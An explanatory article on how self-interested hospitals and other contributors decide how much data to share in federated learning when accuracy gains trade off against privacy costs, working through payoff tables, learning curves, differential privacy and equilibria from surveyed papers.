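# How self-interested participants decide what to contribute to collaborative machine learning when accuracy costs privacy

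## What does a contributor to shared training gain, and what does it give away?

In collaborative machine learning, several people or organisations train one model on data that each holds separately, usually because none has enough data alone. A hospital that sees only a few patients a year with a slow-growing brain tumour cannot train a reliable model to outline that tumour on MRI scans, but ten such hospitals together might. Each hospital is a *contributor*, a party that can supply data or something computed from data, and each decides for itself how much to supply. When a hospital makes a larger *contribution*, it usually improves the model for every hospital that uses it, but it also puts the privacy of its own patients at greater risk. The value of contributing depends on what the other hospitals do, so researchers analyse the decision with game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent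 choices.

### How hospitals train together

Confidentiality rules often forbid the hospitals from copying all their scans to one computer and training there. Federated learning is the common alternative. In each round, a central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital keeps its scans on site, trains the model on them briefly, and sends back an *update*. The update is either the model's changed parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or a gradient, which gives the direction to change those numbers to better fit the hospital's data. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the improved model for the next round.

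Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, applied this procedure to 17,022 patients of 21 Brazilian hospitals, and the models settled after about five rounds. They compared the shared models with each hospital's *outside option*, which is what it gets by staying out, in this case a model it trains alone. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.37 in AUC from a shared random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), though with so few patients the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.63. At the two largest hospitals, two of the three kinds of model did slightly better when the hospital trained them alone. For most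 of the 21 hospitals, the interval around the gain included zero.

*Exploring the limits of localization* also found that small hospitals gain more from shared training. Models that drew on 43,926 heart operations at 23 hospitals predicted kidney injury better than local models did. This makes the bargain awkward, because the hospitals that could contribute the most records benefit least from joining.

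### Why each further record adds less

Suppose the hospitals wanted only an average, such as the mean tumour volume, and that volumes vary between patients with variance σ². An average over n patients has variance σ²/n, so each added patient reduces the variance by less than the one before. Adding 100 patients to an initial 100 reduces it by 0.005σ². Adding 100 to an initial 1,000 reduces it by about 0.00009σ², roughly one fifty-fifth as much.

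Diagnostic models are more complicated than averages, but their accuracy also tends to level off as data is added. Deverdun, Clain and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond proof-of-concept*, trained a tumour-outlining model at Montpellier University Hospital on four sets of MRI exams and scored how far its outlines overlapped with those of neuroradiologists, where 1 means complete overlap. The median score was 0.82 with 318 exams, 0.89 with 1,009 and 0.93 with 1,771. The score therefore rose by about 0.010 per hundred extra exams in the first step and 0.005 in the second. Another 200 exams brought no measurable improvement. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the smallest set came from an earlier study with few three-dimensional scans, so the data grew in variety as well as amount.

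Not every model follows the rule. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured accuracy against training-set size for a wide range of standard methods on tables of data. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, either because more data made the model worse at some point or because the gains did not shrink steadily. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a basic neural network. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* found that 72% of 39 image-recognition networks violated the "more data is better" rule on brain-tumour scans. A smoothly flattening curve is a reasonable starting assumption for a game about data, but a hospital would want to check it on its own model before relying on it.

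### What an update reveals

Even if the scans never leave the hospital, its updates reveal some information about them because the hospital computes the updates from the scans. In certain networks, simple division can recover a record. This can happen in a layer where each unit multiplies the incoming record x by a set of weights and adds a constant, the bias. If one record activates a unit, the gradient for the weights is g·x and the gradient for the bias is g, with the same number g in both. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to get x. When an update covers many records, the division gives a weighted average of them, and an attacker has to separate the individual records.

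Gradient reconstruction attacks, also called gradient inversion, recover training data from the updates a contributor shares. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious server can recover exact rows of tabular data from large batches and verify that the rows are right. Membership inference attacks try only to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *United We Defend* (2026) surveys attacks that infer this from the updates themselves or from how the model's error on that record changes over the rounds.

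Membership inference works because overfitted models are more confident about records they trained on (*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, 2026). Learning that a patient's record was in the training data can amount to learning the patient's diagnosis. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) recounts how published averages from genetic studies allowed someone who had a person's genome to work out, at least in theory, whether that person belonged to the group with the disease. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access to such averages.

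If the server is honest, the tumour-scanning hospitals perhaps need not worry much about it reconstructing their scans. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied a server that follows the rules but inspects everything it receives. They judged image reconstruction improbable against modern networks, even when an update comes from a single image. Their conclusion excludes servers that tamper with the model and attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the data, and they leave open whether it holds for data other than images. It therefore does not cover a hospital that shares laboratory values through a server it does not trust.

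The *privacy cost*, the loss that a contributor assigns to what its contribution reveals, can include legal trouble as well as the risk of an attack, and legal trouble can arise even if no data leaks. In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, asked the country's privacy regulator, IMY, about a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY replied in March 2023 that each provider could, with some effort, extract personal data about the other's patients, so combining their local training would count as disclosing that data. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project ended after its pilot, and Swedish regulators have since become more favorable to the technique.

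### Withholding records and adding noise

A hospital that wants to join and still limit this cost has two main tools. It can withhold records and train on, say, 500 of its 1,000 patients. Or it can train on all of them and add random noise to the update before sending it. (There are variants: Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017), in *Together or Alone*, also consider deleting sensitive columns, which withholds part of every record.)

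Adding noise and withholding data can reduce accuracy by exactly the same amount. In the averaging example, with σ² = 1 for simplicity, a hospital with 1,000 patients can report the average with variance 1/1,000. If it adds noise that also has variance 1/1,000, the total variance is 1/500, the same as for an exact average over 500 patients. Several of the games measure such a contribution by its *precision*, λ, which is one divided by the variance. The noise in this example lowers λ from 1,000 to 500.

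Withholding records and adding noise affect patients very differently. Withholding protects half of them completely and gives the other half no guarantee, while noise gives all of them weaker protection. Dwork and Roth call the reasoning behind withholding "just a few", meaning that a release exposes a small number of people and protects the rest. They grant that this can be a defensible social judgement, but note that the exposed people may be those who need privacy most.

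Differential privacy is the standard way to say how strong that protection is. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

One patient's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. A smaller ε means more privacy and, for a given method, more noise.

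The classic example is a survey about an embarrassing trait. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People with the trait say "yes" three times in four, and people without it one time in four. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent has the trait, but the researcher can still estimate how common the trait is by doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting one half. The coin flips make this estimate less precise. For a trait that one person in ten has, the survey needs roughly nine times as many respondents to be as accurate as one in which everyone answers truthfully.

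Privacy losses add up over repeated releases, so a hospital that joins five training rounds at ε = 0.2 each is guaranteed only ε = 1 overall by the basic composition rule. The guarantee also covers one record, which may not be one person. The Montpellier data held 1,971 exams of 207 patients. If the protected unit were the exam, a patient with ten exams would have a guarantee of only 10ε. Claims about differential privacy are easy to misread in this way. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from the US standards agency NIST to help organisations assess them.

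### Two hospitals and one model

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, cannot build a useful model by themselves. A university offers to run the server and give the finished model to both, even if only one contributes. The model is worth 4 points to each hospital if one contributes and 7 if both do, since the second set of records adds less than the first. Each hospital that contributes loses privacy worth 5 points. These invented numbers put accuracy and privacy on one scale, which in practice depends on how much a hospital cares about each. In the next section's formulas for these payoffs, w is the weight a hospital places on accuracy.

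| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 4 |
| A withholds | A gets 4, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each entry is a *payoff*, the value of the model minus any privacy cost. A hospital's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, taking the other's choice as fixed. If B contributes, A gets 4 by withholding and 2 by contributing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −1 by contributing. Withholding is A's best response in both cases, and the same is true for B. So the bottom-right cell, where both withhold, is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which neither hospital gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer the top-left cell, where both contribute. That cell is also the *social optimum*, the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs.

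The university's promise to share the model with everyone invites *free-riding*, which means using the model while contributing little or nothing. Economists call something a *public good* when nobody can be kept from using it and one user's benefit takes nothing from another's. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) describes the shared model in similar terms: every participant benefits from its accuracy, while each contributor bears the burden of its own contribution.

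When the privacy cost is below 4, a hospital gains by contributing if the other does not. Below 3, it gains by contributing even if the other does. Between 3 and 4, exactly one hospital contributes and the other free-rides. The second contribution is worth 6 to the pair, because both hospitals use the better model, so joint contribution is the social optimum at any cost below 6. Between 3 and 6, the hospitals contribute less than would be best for them together, although each is making its best choice given what the other does.

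The incentive to contribute is even weaker when each hospital can train alone, because it can then use its own records without losing any privacy. *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains* (Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model of this kind in which participants estimate an average. Each participant's error depends on its own data and on what the others send, so what it sends helps only the others. Such a hospital has a reason to contribute only if its access to the others' reports depends on contributing, and only if taking part leaves it better off than training alone.

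Free-riding can also waste effort without making the model any worse. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with two participants, to which we can add numbers. Suppose 98% of hospital A's scans show one condition and 2% show another, while hospital B's shares are reversed. Each hospital wants a 95% chance that the training data include at least one scan of each condition. One randomly chosen scan from each hospital is enough. If B sends nothing, A has to supply 149 scans to reach the same target. That is an equilibrium, since B already meets its target without contributing and A would miss its own with fewer scans. One scan each is also an equilibrium, and nothing in the game determines which of the two the hospitals will reach.

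## How is the choice of how much to contribute written as a game?

The two-hospital table had one cell for each combination of choices. When N hospitals can each supply any number of records, a formula has to take its place. Let x_i stand for what contributor i supplies. Most of the games in this literature give that contributor the payoff

u_i = w_i · b_i(x_1, …, x_N) − c_i · g(x_i).

The first term is the benefit from accuracy. b_i measures how much contributor i's model improves, which depends on what everyone contributes, and the accuracy weight w_i converts that improvement into payoff. The second term is the harm from lost privacy. g measures how much i's own contribution reveals, and c_i is the payoff i loses per unit revealed.

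The values of c_i and w_i affect i's choice only through their ratio, c_i/w_i. Dividing u_i by w_i gives b_i − (c_i/w_i) · g, and dividing all of i's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best. Pejó and colleagues, who give each party one weight for accuracy and another for privacy, prove that a party shares without any protection when its ratio is low enough and shares nothing when it is high enough. Tsoy and colleagues define their accuracy weight as a ratio from the start. What is best for the group also depends on the sizes of c_i and w_i, because a hospital with w = 2 and c = 10 behaves like one with w = 1 and c = 5, but its gains and losses count double in the sum of payoffs.

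The same formula can represent a fixed target, as in the game of Procaccia and colleagues, where each participant wants its error below a chosen level with a chosen confidence. The benefit then jumps from 0 to 1 at the target, and w_i is large enough that the participant would rather contribute what the target requires than miss it.

### What contributors choose, and what they get by staying out

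The models differ in what x_i is. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022), it is a number of records. It is also a number of records in *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2022), where companies sell services based on the shared model and divide the profit, and in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026), where one party's records can be more useful to some participants than to others.

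An older line of work lets people choose how much noise to add to their data. In *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013), each person chooses the variance of the noise added to a private value, such as the result of a medical exam. *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) simplifies the task to estimating a population average. Each person chooses a precision λ between 0, which means refusing to contribute, and 1/σ², which means handing over the true value. The analyst gives more precise reports more weight, and the variance of the estimate is one divided by the sum of all the precisions.

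More recent games define players' choices in terms of differential privacy. In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026), each player decides whether to join a coalition and, if so, at what privacy level ε. *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) has each client pick a privacy setting from a fixed list and studies what happens as the number of clients grows very large.

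| Model | What a contributor chooses | Accuracy | Outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues | Number of records | Common, if everyone gets the full model | Training alone, still paying the cost per record |
| Alkarmi and colleagues | Number of records, up to a limit | Differs by party | Training alone, still paying the cost per record |
| Huang and colleagues | Number of records, up to what it holds | Common, with the profit divided by a rule | Supplying nothing and taking whatever share the rule gives |
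| Chessa and colleagues | Precision λ | Common | Reporting nothing and still using the estimate |
| Pejó and colleagues | Privacy level from 0 to 1, through withholding or noise | Differs by party | Training alone at no privacy cost |
| Tsoy and colleagues | Whether to accept the noise level a protocol sets | Differs by party | Training alone at no privacy cost |
| Bassily and colleagues | Whether to join, and ε | Common to members | One's own data point at no privacy cost |
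| Zhao and Chen | Privacy setting from a list | One model, which each client scores on its own data | None: every client takes part |

### Two settings that look alike

The last column covers two different situations. In the *pool-only* setting, nobody can produce the model or estimate without the pool, so a contributor who stays out uses whatever the others produce. The game of Chessa and colleagues is the clearest example. A patient can't learn much about a population's average blood pressure from one reading, but can read the published average whether or not it includes that reading. If a model is trained on M records in total and contributor i supplied m_i of them, then by staying out, contributor i would get w times the accuracy of a model trained on the other M − m_i records and lose no privacy.

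In the *stand-alone* setting, each party can train a model on its own data without revealing anything, which describes a large hospital better than a patient. The hospital already has a model, so b_i is only the improvement over that model, and contributing is worthwhile only if this improvement outweighs the loss of privacy. Pejó and colleagues therefore set the payoff from training alone to zero. They also use the distinction between parties that can train alone and those that can't to explain why they and Chessa and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about whether it can be stable for nobody to contribute.

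The settings are easy to confuse because the cost c·m has two meanings. Karimireddy and colleagues introduce it as the cost of producing m data points, for instance by paying people to drive test cars, and add that it may also represent the risk from revealing them. A car company has to drive the miles whether it trains alone or with others, so it pays c·m either way. A hospital that trains alone has the scans already and reveals none of them. The paper's condition for taking part puts c·m on both sides, where it cancels, which makes sense for the miles and not for the scans. (Once several parties interact, the paper sets privacy concerns aside, so the trouble starts only when a reader carries the privacy interpretation through to the end.)

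The difference is easiest to see in numbers, which need a specific accuracy curve.

### One contributor in the pool-only setting

Suppose a hospital has scans but no means of training a model. A university offers to train one, and no other data exist. The hospital chooses how many records m to hand over, and c is its privacy cost per record. Karimireddy and colleagues use the accuracy curve

accuracy(m) = max(0, a − 2√(k/m)),

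where a is the best accuracy that any amount of data could give and k is the difficulty of the task. They take its shape from a standard result in learning theory, which guarantees with 99% probability that accuracy is at least a certain amount. In that result, k measures how flexible the family of candidate models is, since a more flexible family needs more data to pin down. The hospital's payoff is

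u(m) = w · max(0, a − 2√(k/m)) − c·m.

Accuracy stays at zero until 2√(k/m) falls below a, which requires m > 4k/a². Below that minimum dataset, the hospital gives up privacy and gets nothing for it. Above it, one more record adds w√k · m^(−3/2) to the benefit and c to the cost. The benefit of a further record shrinks as m grows while its cost stays the same, so the payoff peaks where the two are equal:

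w√k · m^(−3/2) = c, and therefore m* = k^(1/3) · (w/c)^(2/3).

At m*, the accuracy lost to limited data, 2√(k/m*), equals 2(kc/w)^(1/3), and the privacy cost equals w(kc/w)^(1/3). The payoff is therefore

u(m*) = w · [a − 3(kc/w)^(1/3)].

The hospital can always get zero by giving nothing, so it contributes only if this expression is positive. That gives a cut-off of c/w = a³/(27k), above which the hospital keeps all its records.

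The paper gives a cut-off of a³/(3k) and a minimum dataset size of 4a²/k, but neither follows from its accuracy curve. The paper's payoff formula, which matches the one above when w = 1, is already negative at that cut-off. The stated minimum would also mean that a harder task needs less data.

With a = 0.95, k = 10, w = 1 and c = 0.0001, the minimum dataset is about 44 records, and the payoff changes with m as follows.

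| Records | Accuracy | Privacy cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.010 | 0.308 |
| 500 | 0.667 | 0.050 | 0.617 |
| 1,000 | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| 2,000 | 0.809 | 0.200 | 0.609 |

The hospital's best choice is to contribute 1,000 records, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 and a payoff of 0.65. A hospital with only 500 records would contribute all of them, because the payoff is still rising at 500. As the task gets harder, the hospital contributes more records at first and then none. At k = 80 it contributes 2,000 records for an accuracy of only 0.55, and once k passes about 317 it contributes nothing.

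The contribution also drops to zero abruptly. With k back at 10, the cut-off for c is about 0.0032. Just below it, the hospital still gives about 100 records, more than twice the minimum dataset, and gets an accuracy of about 0.32 at a privacy cost of about 0.32. Just above it, the hospital gives nothing. The minimum dataset causes this jump, which does not occur with the accuracy curve that Alkarmi and colleagues use, 1 − (S + 1)^(−β), where S is the amount of useful data and β lies between 0 and 1. There the first record already has some value, so a lone contributor would reduce its contribution smoothly to zero as c/w rises to β. Karimireddy and colleagues defend the minimum with the example of a self-driving car, which has to pass safety regulation before it earns anything. A diagnostic model that doctors refuse to use below some accuracy would be similar.

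The simple curve's shape is more reliable than its exact values. The curve leaves out parts of the learning-theory guarantee, so it gives an accuracy of 0.75 at 1,000 records when the full guarantee gives only about 0.46. The guarantee is also a lower bound, and real models often do much better.

### The same numbers when each hospital can train alone

Suppose instead that two hospitals hold 1,000 records each, can each train their own model, and receive the joint model only if they contribute everything. Each hospital reaches an accuracy of 0.75 alone and 0.809 with the joint model. With the same w and c, the payoff from joining is 0.809 − 0.1 = 0.709.

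If training alone also costs 0.1, as it would for a company that has to collect the data first, the outside option is worth 0.65 and both should join. If the cost is a loss of privacy, training alone avoids it and is worth the full 0.75, so both should stay out. The improvement of 0.059 from joining is less than the 0.1 cost of revealing 1,000 records, so c would have to fall from 0.0001 to below about 0.00006 for joining to be worthwhile.

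Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, with similar participants and under mild conditions, two payment schemes leave nobody worse off than training alone. In their model, a participant that trains alone also bears the cost of its data. The guarantee therefore covers the cost of gathering data, but does not automatically extend to hospitals that worry only about what they reveal.

### Does privacy cost add up record by record?

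The solution m* depends on the assumption that the privacy cost of using 2,000 records is exactly twice that of using 1,000. Huang and colleagues allow the cost to rise faster than the number of records, reasoning that an attack exposes more data when a client has used more, and treat a linear cost as a special case.

Evidence from membership inference attacks suggests that the total may rise more slowly than the number of records. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on image classifiers that started from a large pre-trained network. It measures the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members the attacker identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. The advantage fell steadily as the number of examples per class grew. In the paper's simplified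 mathematical model, it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so four times as many examples halve it. Under this model, if one hospital supplies all the examples, the expected number of patients it exposes beyond chance grows only with the square root of m.

If the privacy cost of 1,000 records is held at 0.1, the lone hospital's best contribution still depends on how the cost grows. It doubles to 2,000 records if the cost grows with the square root of m, and falls to about 760 if the cost grows with the square of m. The square-root case also violates an assumption that Huang and colleagues use to prove that an equilibrium exists, which is that each extra record adds at least as much cost as the one before. Karimireddy and colleagues say their results extend to general costs that satisfy this assumption.

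A hospital might still have good reason to reject the square root if it worries about its few patients with very unusual scans. In the experiments of Tobaben and colleagues, the risk to the most exposed individuals fell more slowly than the average risk, and protecting them adequately would take an extremely large dataset.

For language models, the total appears to have a ceiling. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. As they added data, the models memorised until that capacity was full, then memorised less about the specific dataset as they learned general patterns. A model with a million parameters could hold about 450 kilobytes, however many records it was trained on. This limits what someone can extract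 from the finished model, but not what a server can extract from the updates during training, which adds up over rounds. That sum need not grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Zhao and Chen note that the ε of a standard noise method grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it is roughly ten times as large after 100 rounds as after one.

Some of the cost may not depend on m. The Swedish regulator's objection to joint training applied to the disclosure itself, and a legal dispute over 50 patients might cost nearly as much as one over 5,000. A fixed cost leaves m* unchanged because it doesn't affect the cost of adding another record, but it can keep the hospital from joining. In the example, any fixed cost above 0.65 would keep it out.

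The same problem arises in games about noise, but in different units. For a coalition of a given size, Bassily and colleagues let the privacy cost rise in proportion to ε. They add Laplace noise, a standard choice in differential privacy, with variance 2/ε² for a value between 0 and 1. When the noise is large, the precision of the report is therefore about ε²/2. Going from ε = 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the privacy cost and quadruples the precision, so the cost rises fastest with the first small increases in precision. Tsoy and colleagues let the cost rise with ε², so at first it rises roughly in proportion to precision. Chessa and colleagues assume that the first small increase in precision adds almost no privacy cost, so each person in their game gains by reporting at least a little. A "linear" privacy cost can therefore have opposite implications for whether someone contributes anything, depending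 on whether it is linear in ε or in the precision λ. Neither seems obviously right to me as a description of what people fear, and the choice in these papers is mostly based on convenience or precedent.

### Does everyone know everyone's weights?

A lone hospital needs to know only its own w and c. With several contributors, each has to predict what the others will supply, and most of these games assume that it can do this from their weights. Chessa and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's costs. In the game of Pejó and colleagues, all weights and the accuracy each party reaches alone are public. Bassily and colleagues add the assumption that all players are rational and know that the others are too.

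The assumption that participants' costs are known is reasonable for some costs. Karimireddy and colleagues justify it by pointing out that anyone can estimate what it takes to drive a test car for an hour. But others can't look up how much a hospital fears a leak, and the hospital may have reason to exaggerate, because the others may contribute more if they believe it never will.

The two-hospital game shows what changes when a weight is secret. In that game, hospital A gained 4 points by contributing if B withheld and 3 if B contributed. Suppose A's privacy cost is 3.5, so A wants to contribute only if B does not. If A does not know B's cost and thinks B will contribute with probability q, A gains 4 − q on average by contributing, so it contributes if q is below one half. Two hospitals with the same data and costs can therefore choose differently because they hold different beliefs about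 another hospital's privacy cost.

Some choices require less knowledge. Once a coalition has formed in Bassily and colleagues' model, a member can choose its best ε from its own cost and the number of members, because each member's noise adds separately to the variance. It needs the others' costs only to decide whether the coalition is worth joining. Contributors who can see one another's contributions and adjust their own over several rounds may also reach an equilibrium without knowing any weights, although a hospital cannot take back records it has already revealed.

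An organiser can try to get contributors to reveal their costs. Karimireddy and colleagues design a scheme for doing this when nobody can verify the costs, and find that the organiser has to leave contributors some extra benefit, which economists call an *information rent*, so that they do better by telling the truth. The accuracy curve is also hard to obtain. Pejó and colleagues point out that two parties can't compute exactly how much accuracy they would gain without their joint dataset, which they hesitate to create, so they have to approximate the gain before they can write down the game.

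## When is it stable for nobody to contribute?

With the payoffs in place, the easiest outcome to check is the one in which every contribution is zero. It is a *zero-contribution equilibrium* if no contributor gains by being the only one to give. Let b_i(x) be the benefit to contributor i when it supplies x and everyone else supplies nothing. Zero is an equilibrium if, for every contributor and every amount x,

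w_i · [b_i(x) − b_i(0)] ≤ c_i · g(x).

The left side is what a lone contributor gains in accuracy, and the right side is what it loses in privacy.

An equilibrium where nobody contributes is a *corner solution*, because each choice lies at the edge of the allowed range. At an equilibrium inside the range, the gain and loss from a small change must balance. At zero, a contributor can only increase its contribution, and its payoff may fall steeply as it does. Larger contributions must be checked too, because with the accuracy curve of Karimireddy and colleagues, the first record always lowers the payoff, but a hospital contributing alone may still gain by sharing 1,000.

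The inequality applies only to a participant who contributes alone, so it does not determine what that participant would do if others contributed too. The participant may never gain from contributing, or may gain only if others contribute in return. Its own data may also benefit it somewhat, but not enough to justify contributing unless others add theirs.

### When giving never pays

Nobody contributes when the privacy cost exceeds anything a participant could gain by contributing. In the two-hospital table, a privacy cost of 5 was high enough to do this. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) notes the same possibility in a different model, where every participant's best effort is zero if the marginal cost is too high. In both games, someone would contribute if the cost were low enough.

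In the mean-estimation model of Tsoy and colleagues, a lower cost would not help. Each of N parties wants to know the same quantity and has its own average of it, with precision ρ. It can send the others this average plus random noise of variance α_i². Its privacy loss is κ²/α_i², where κ measures how strong the privacy concern is, so more noise means a smaller loss. A message with that noise has precision β_i = 1/(1/ρ + α_i²). Party i combines its own exact average with the messages it receives, whose precisions add up to γ_i, and its payoff is

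u_i = −w_i/(ρ + γ_i) − κ²/α_i².

Party i's own noise appears only in the last term, because γ_i contains only the other parties' messages. For any κ above zero, i's payoff rises with its noise whatever the others do. Its best choice is therefore infinite noise, which amounts to sending nothing. Game theorists call such a choice *dominant*. Every party has the same dominant choice, so nobody shares.

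In the paper, a protocol sets the noise, so the result above describes what would happen if each party chose its own noise level. With ten parties and w = κ = ρ = 1, the paper's formula gives a best common noise variance of 5. Each message then has precision 1/6, so the nine messages a party receives add 1.5 to its own precision of 1. Its squared error falls from 1 to 0.4, and the privacy it loses by sending its own message lowers its payoff by 0.2. Compared with estimating alone, a party's payoff changes as follows:

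| | The other nine share | The other nine withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The party shares | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| The party withholds | +0.6 | 0 |

All ten would be better off if they all shared, but each is better off withholding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

However, a zero-contribution equilibrium does not always leave the parties worse off. Tsoy and colleagues prove that, for identical parties, no common noise level beats training alone when (N − 1)w ≤ κ²ρ². In the example with ten parties, this condition holds once κ reaches 3.

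For parties with different accuracy weights, there is a similar condition with a short derivation. A message of precision β_i costs party i at least κ²β_i in privacy, and the messages it receives are worth at most w_iγ_i/ρ² to it. Comparing the two shows that i gains only if it supplies less than a fraction

ζ_i = w_i/(w_i + κ²ρ²)

of the total precision that all parties send. The fractions that the parties actually supply add up to one, so a deal that benefits everyone requires the ζ_i to add up to more than one. Tsoy and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient. In the example each ζ_i is one half and the sum is 5, so there is plenty of room for a deal, even though no party would carry out its part voluntarily.

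The argument depends on each party being able to combine its own data, at full precision, with whatever the others send. This is easy with averages and harder when the parties train a model together. Tsoy and colleagues also analyse joint training by gradient steps, where a party's noise enters the shared model and makes it worse for that party too. Pejó and colleagues saw this in an experiment on film ratings split between two parties, where protection reduced the accuracy of the party that applied it more than that of its partner. Under such conditions, a party may lose by withholding when others share, but if nobody else shares, it still gains nothing by sharing first.

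### When giving pays only if others give

Pejó and colleagues prove that last point for two parties that can each train alone. Each party chooses a privacy level p from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection). Party 1's benefit, b_1, is zero unless the joint model beats the one it trains alone. The amount it reveals, g, falls from 1 at no protection to 0 at full protection. Full protection by both parties is always an equilibrium (Theorem 1).

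To prove it, suppose party 2 chooses p_2 = 1. The joint model then cannot be better than the one party 1 trains alone, so b_1 is zero for every p_1. Party 1's payoff is −c_1 · g(p_1), which is never positive and reaches zero at p_1 = 1. Full protection is therefore a best response to full protection, and the same reasoning applies to party 2. The result does not depend on the weights, so even two hospitals that care a lot about accuracy and very little about privacy can be stuck at full protection.

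Pejó and colleagues assume that if either party fully protects its data, and so sends nothing, the joint model improves on neither party's own. Their proof that it is stable for nobody to contribute uses only part of this assumption, that a party gains nothing when its partner sends nothing. The other part, that a party gains nothing when it sends nothing itself, rules out free-riding. With two parties, the averages in Tsoy and colleagues' model satisfy the first part but not the second, because a party that sends nothing still receives its partner's message. In that model, withholding is therefore the best reply to a partner who shares, but in Pejó and colleagues' model it need not be.

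The claim that a partner who contributes nothing brings no benefit is hard to dispute. It is less certain that a participant gains nothing when it contributes nothing itself. If a large hospital trains a model on its own patients and shares it, a hospital with 86 patients may well get a better model than its own without revealing anything. The second claim holds if the large hospital refuses to share the model, so it is partly an assumption about the rules of the collaboration.

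The result extends beyond two parties. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, let any number of parties choose between joint and local training. A party that joins has a lower loss when more parties join, and a higher loss when its own data is further from the participants' average. There is always an equilibrium where nobody joins, and always one where some group of parties with similar data joins. In an example using the values from one of their plots, 25 parties have 100 records each, and each party has a loss of 7.9 if it trains alone. If neighbouring parties' means differ by 0.5, it is an equilibrium for all 25 to join. Their losses are then between about 0.3 and 6.3, so every party is better off than if nobody joined.

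In that model, joining does not reduce privacy, so a party that joins alone is no better or worse off. The deadlock is therefore fragile, because if one party did join, its nearest neighbour could cut its own loss from 7.9 to 4.2 by following. If joining reduced privacy even slightly, the deadlock could not be broken this way, because the first party to join would be worse off until another followed.

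The level of privacy protection the parties start with can affect which equilibrium they reach. Pejó and colleagues searched for equilibria on the film ratings by having two parties take turns choosing their best response, starting from no protection. When c/w was at most 0.3 for both, neither party added any protection. A party with a ratio between 0.4 and 0.9 added a little noise (ε = 4), and once either ratio reached 1, the collaboration ended. According to a footnote in the paper, the more protection the parties start with, the wider the range of ratios that leads to no collaboration. Two hospitals that have never worked together start with full protection, and by Theorem 1 neither has a reason to lower its protection while the other keeps full protection.

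### When the task needs a minimum amount of data

In the pool-only setting, where nobody can train a model without the pool, a contributor's own records do improve the model it gets back. It can still be stable for nobody to contribute if a lone contributor's records would cost it more than the resulting model is worth. The following calculation uses the learning-curve model of Karimireddy and colleagues, with a = 0.95, k = 10 and ten hospitals that all have w = 1 and c = 0.004. The cost c is above 0.0032, the cut-off at which a lone hospital stops contributing.

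Suppose first that no other hospital contributes. By the formula for m*, a lone hospital's best positive contribution is about 85 records, which gives an accuracy of 0.266 at a privacy cost of 0.342, for a payoff of −0.076. Contributing nothing gives a higher payoff, zero, so it is an equilibrium for all ten hospitals to contribute nothing.

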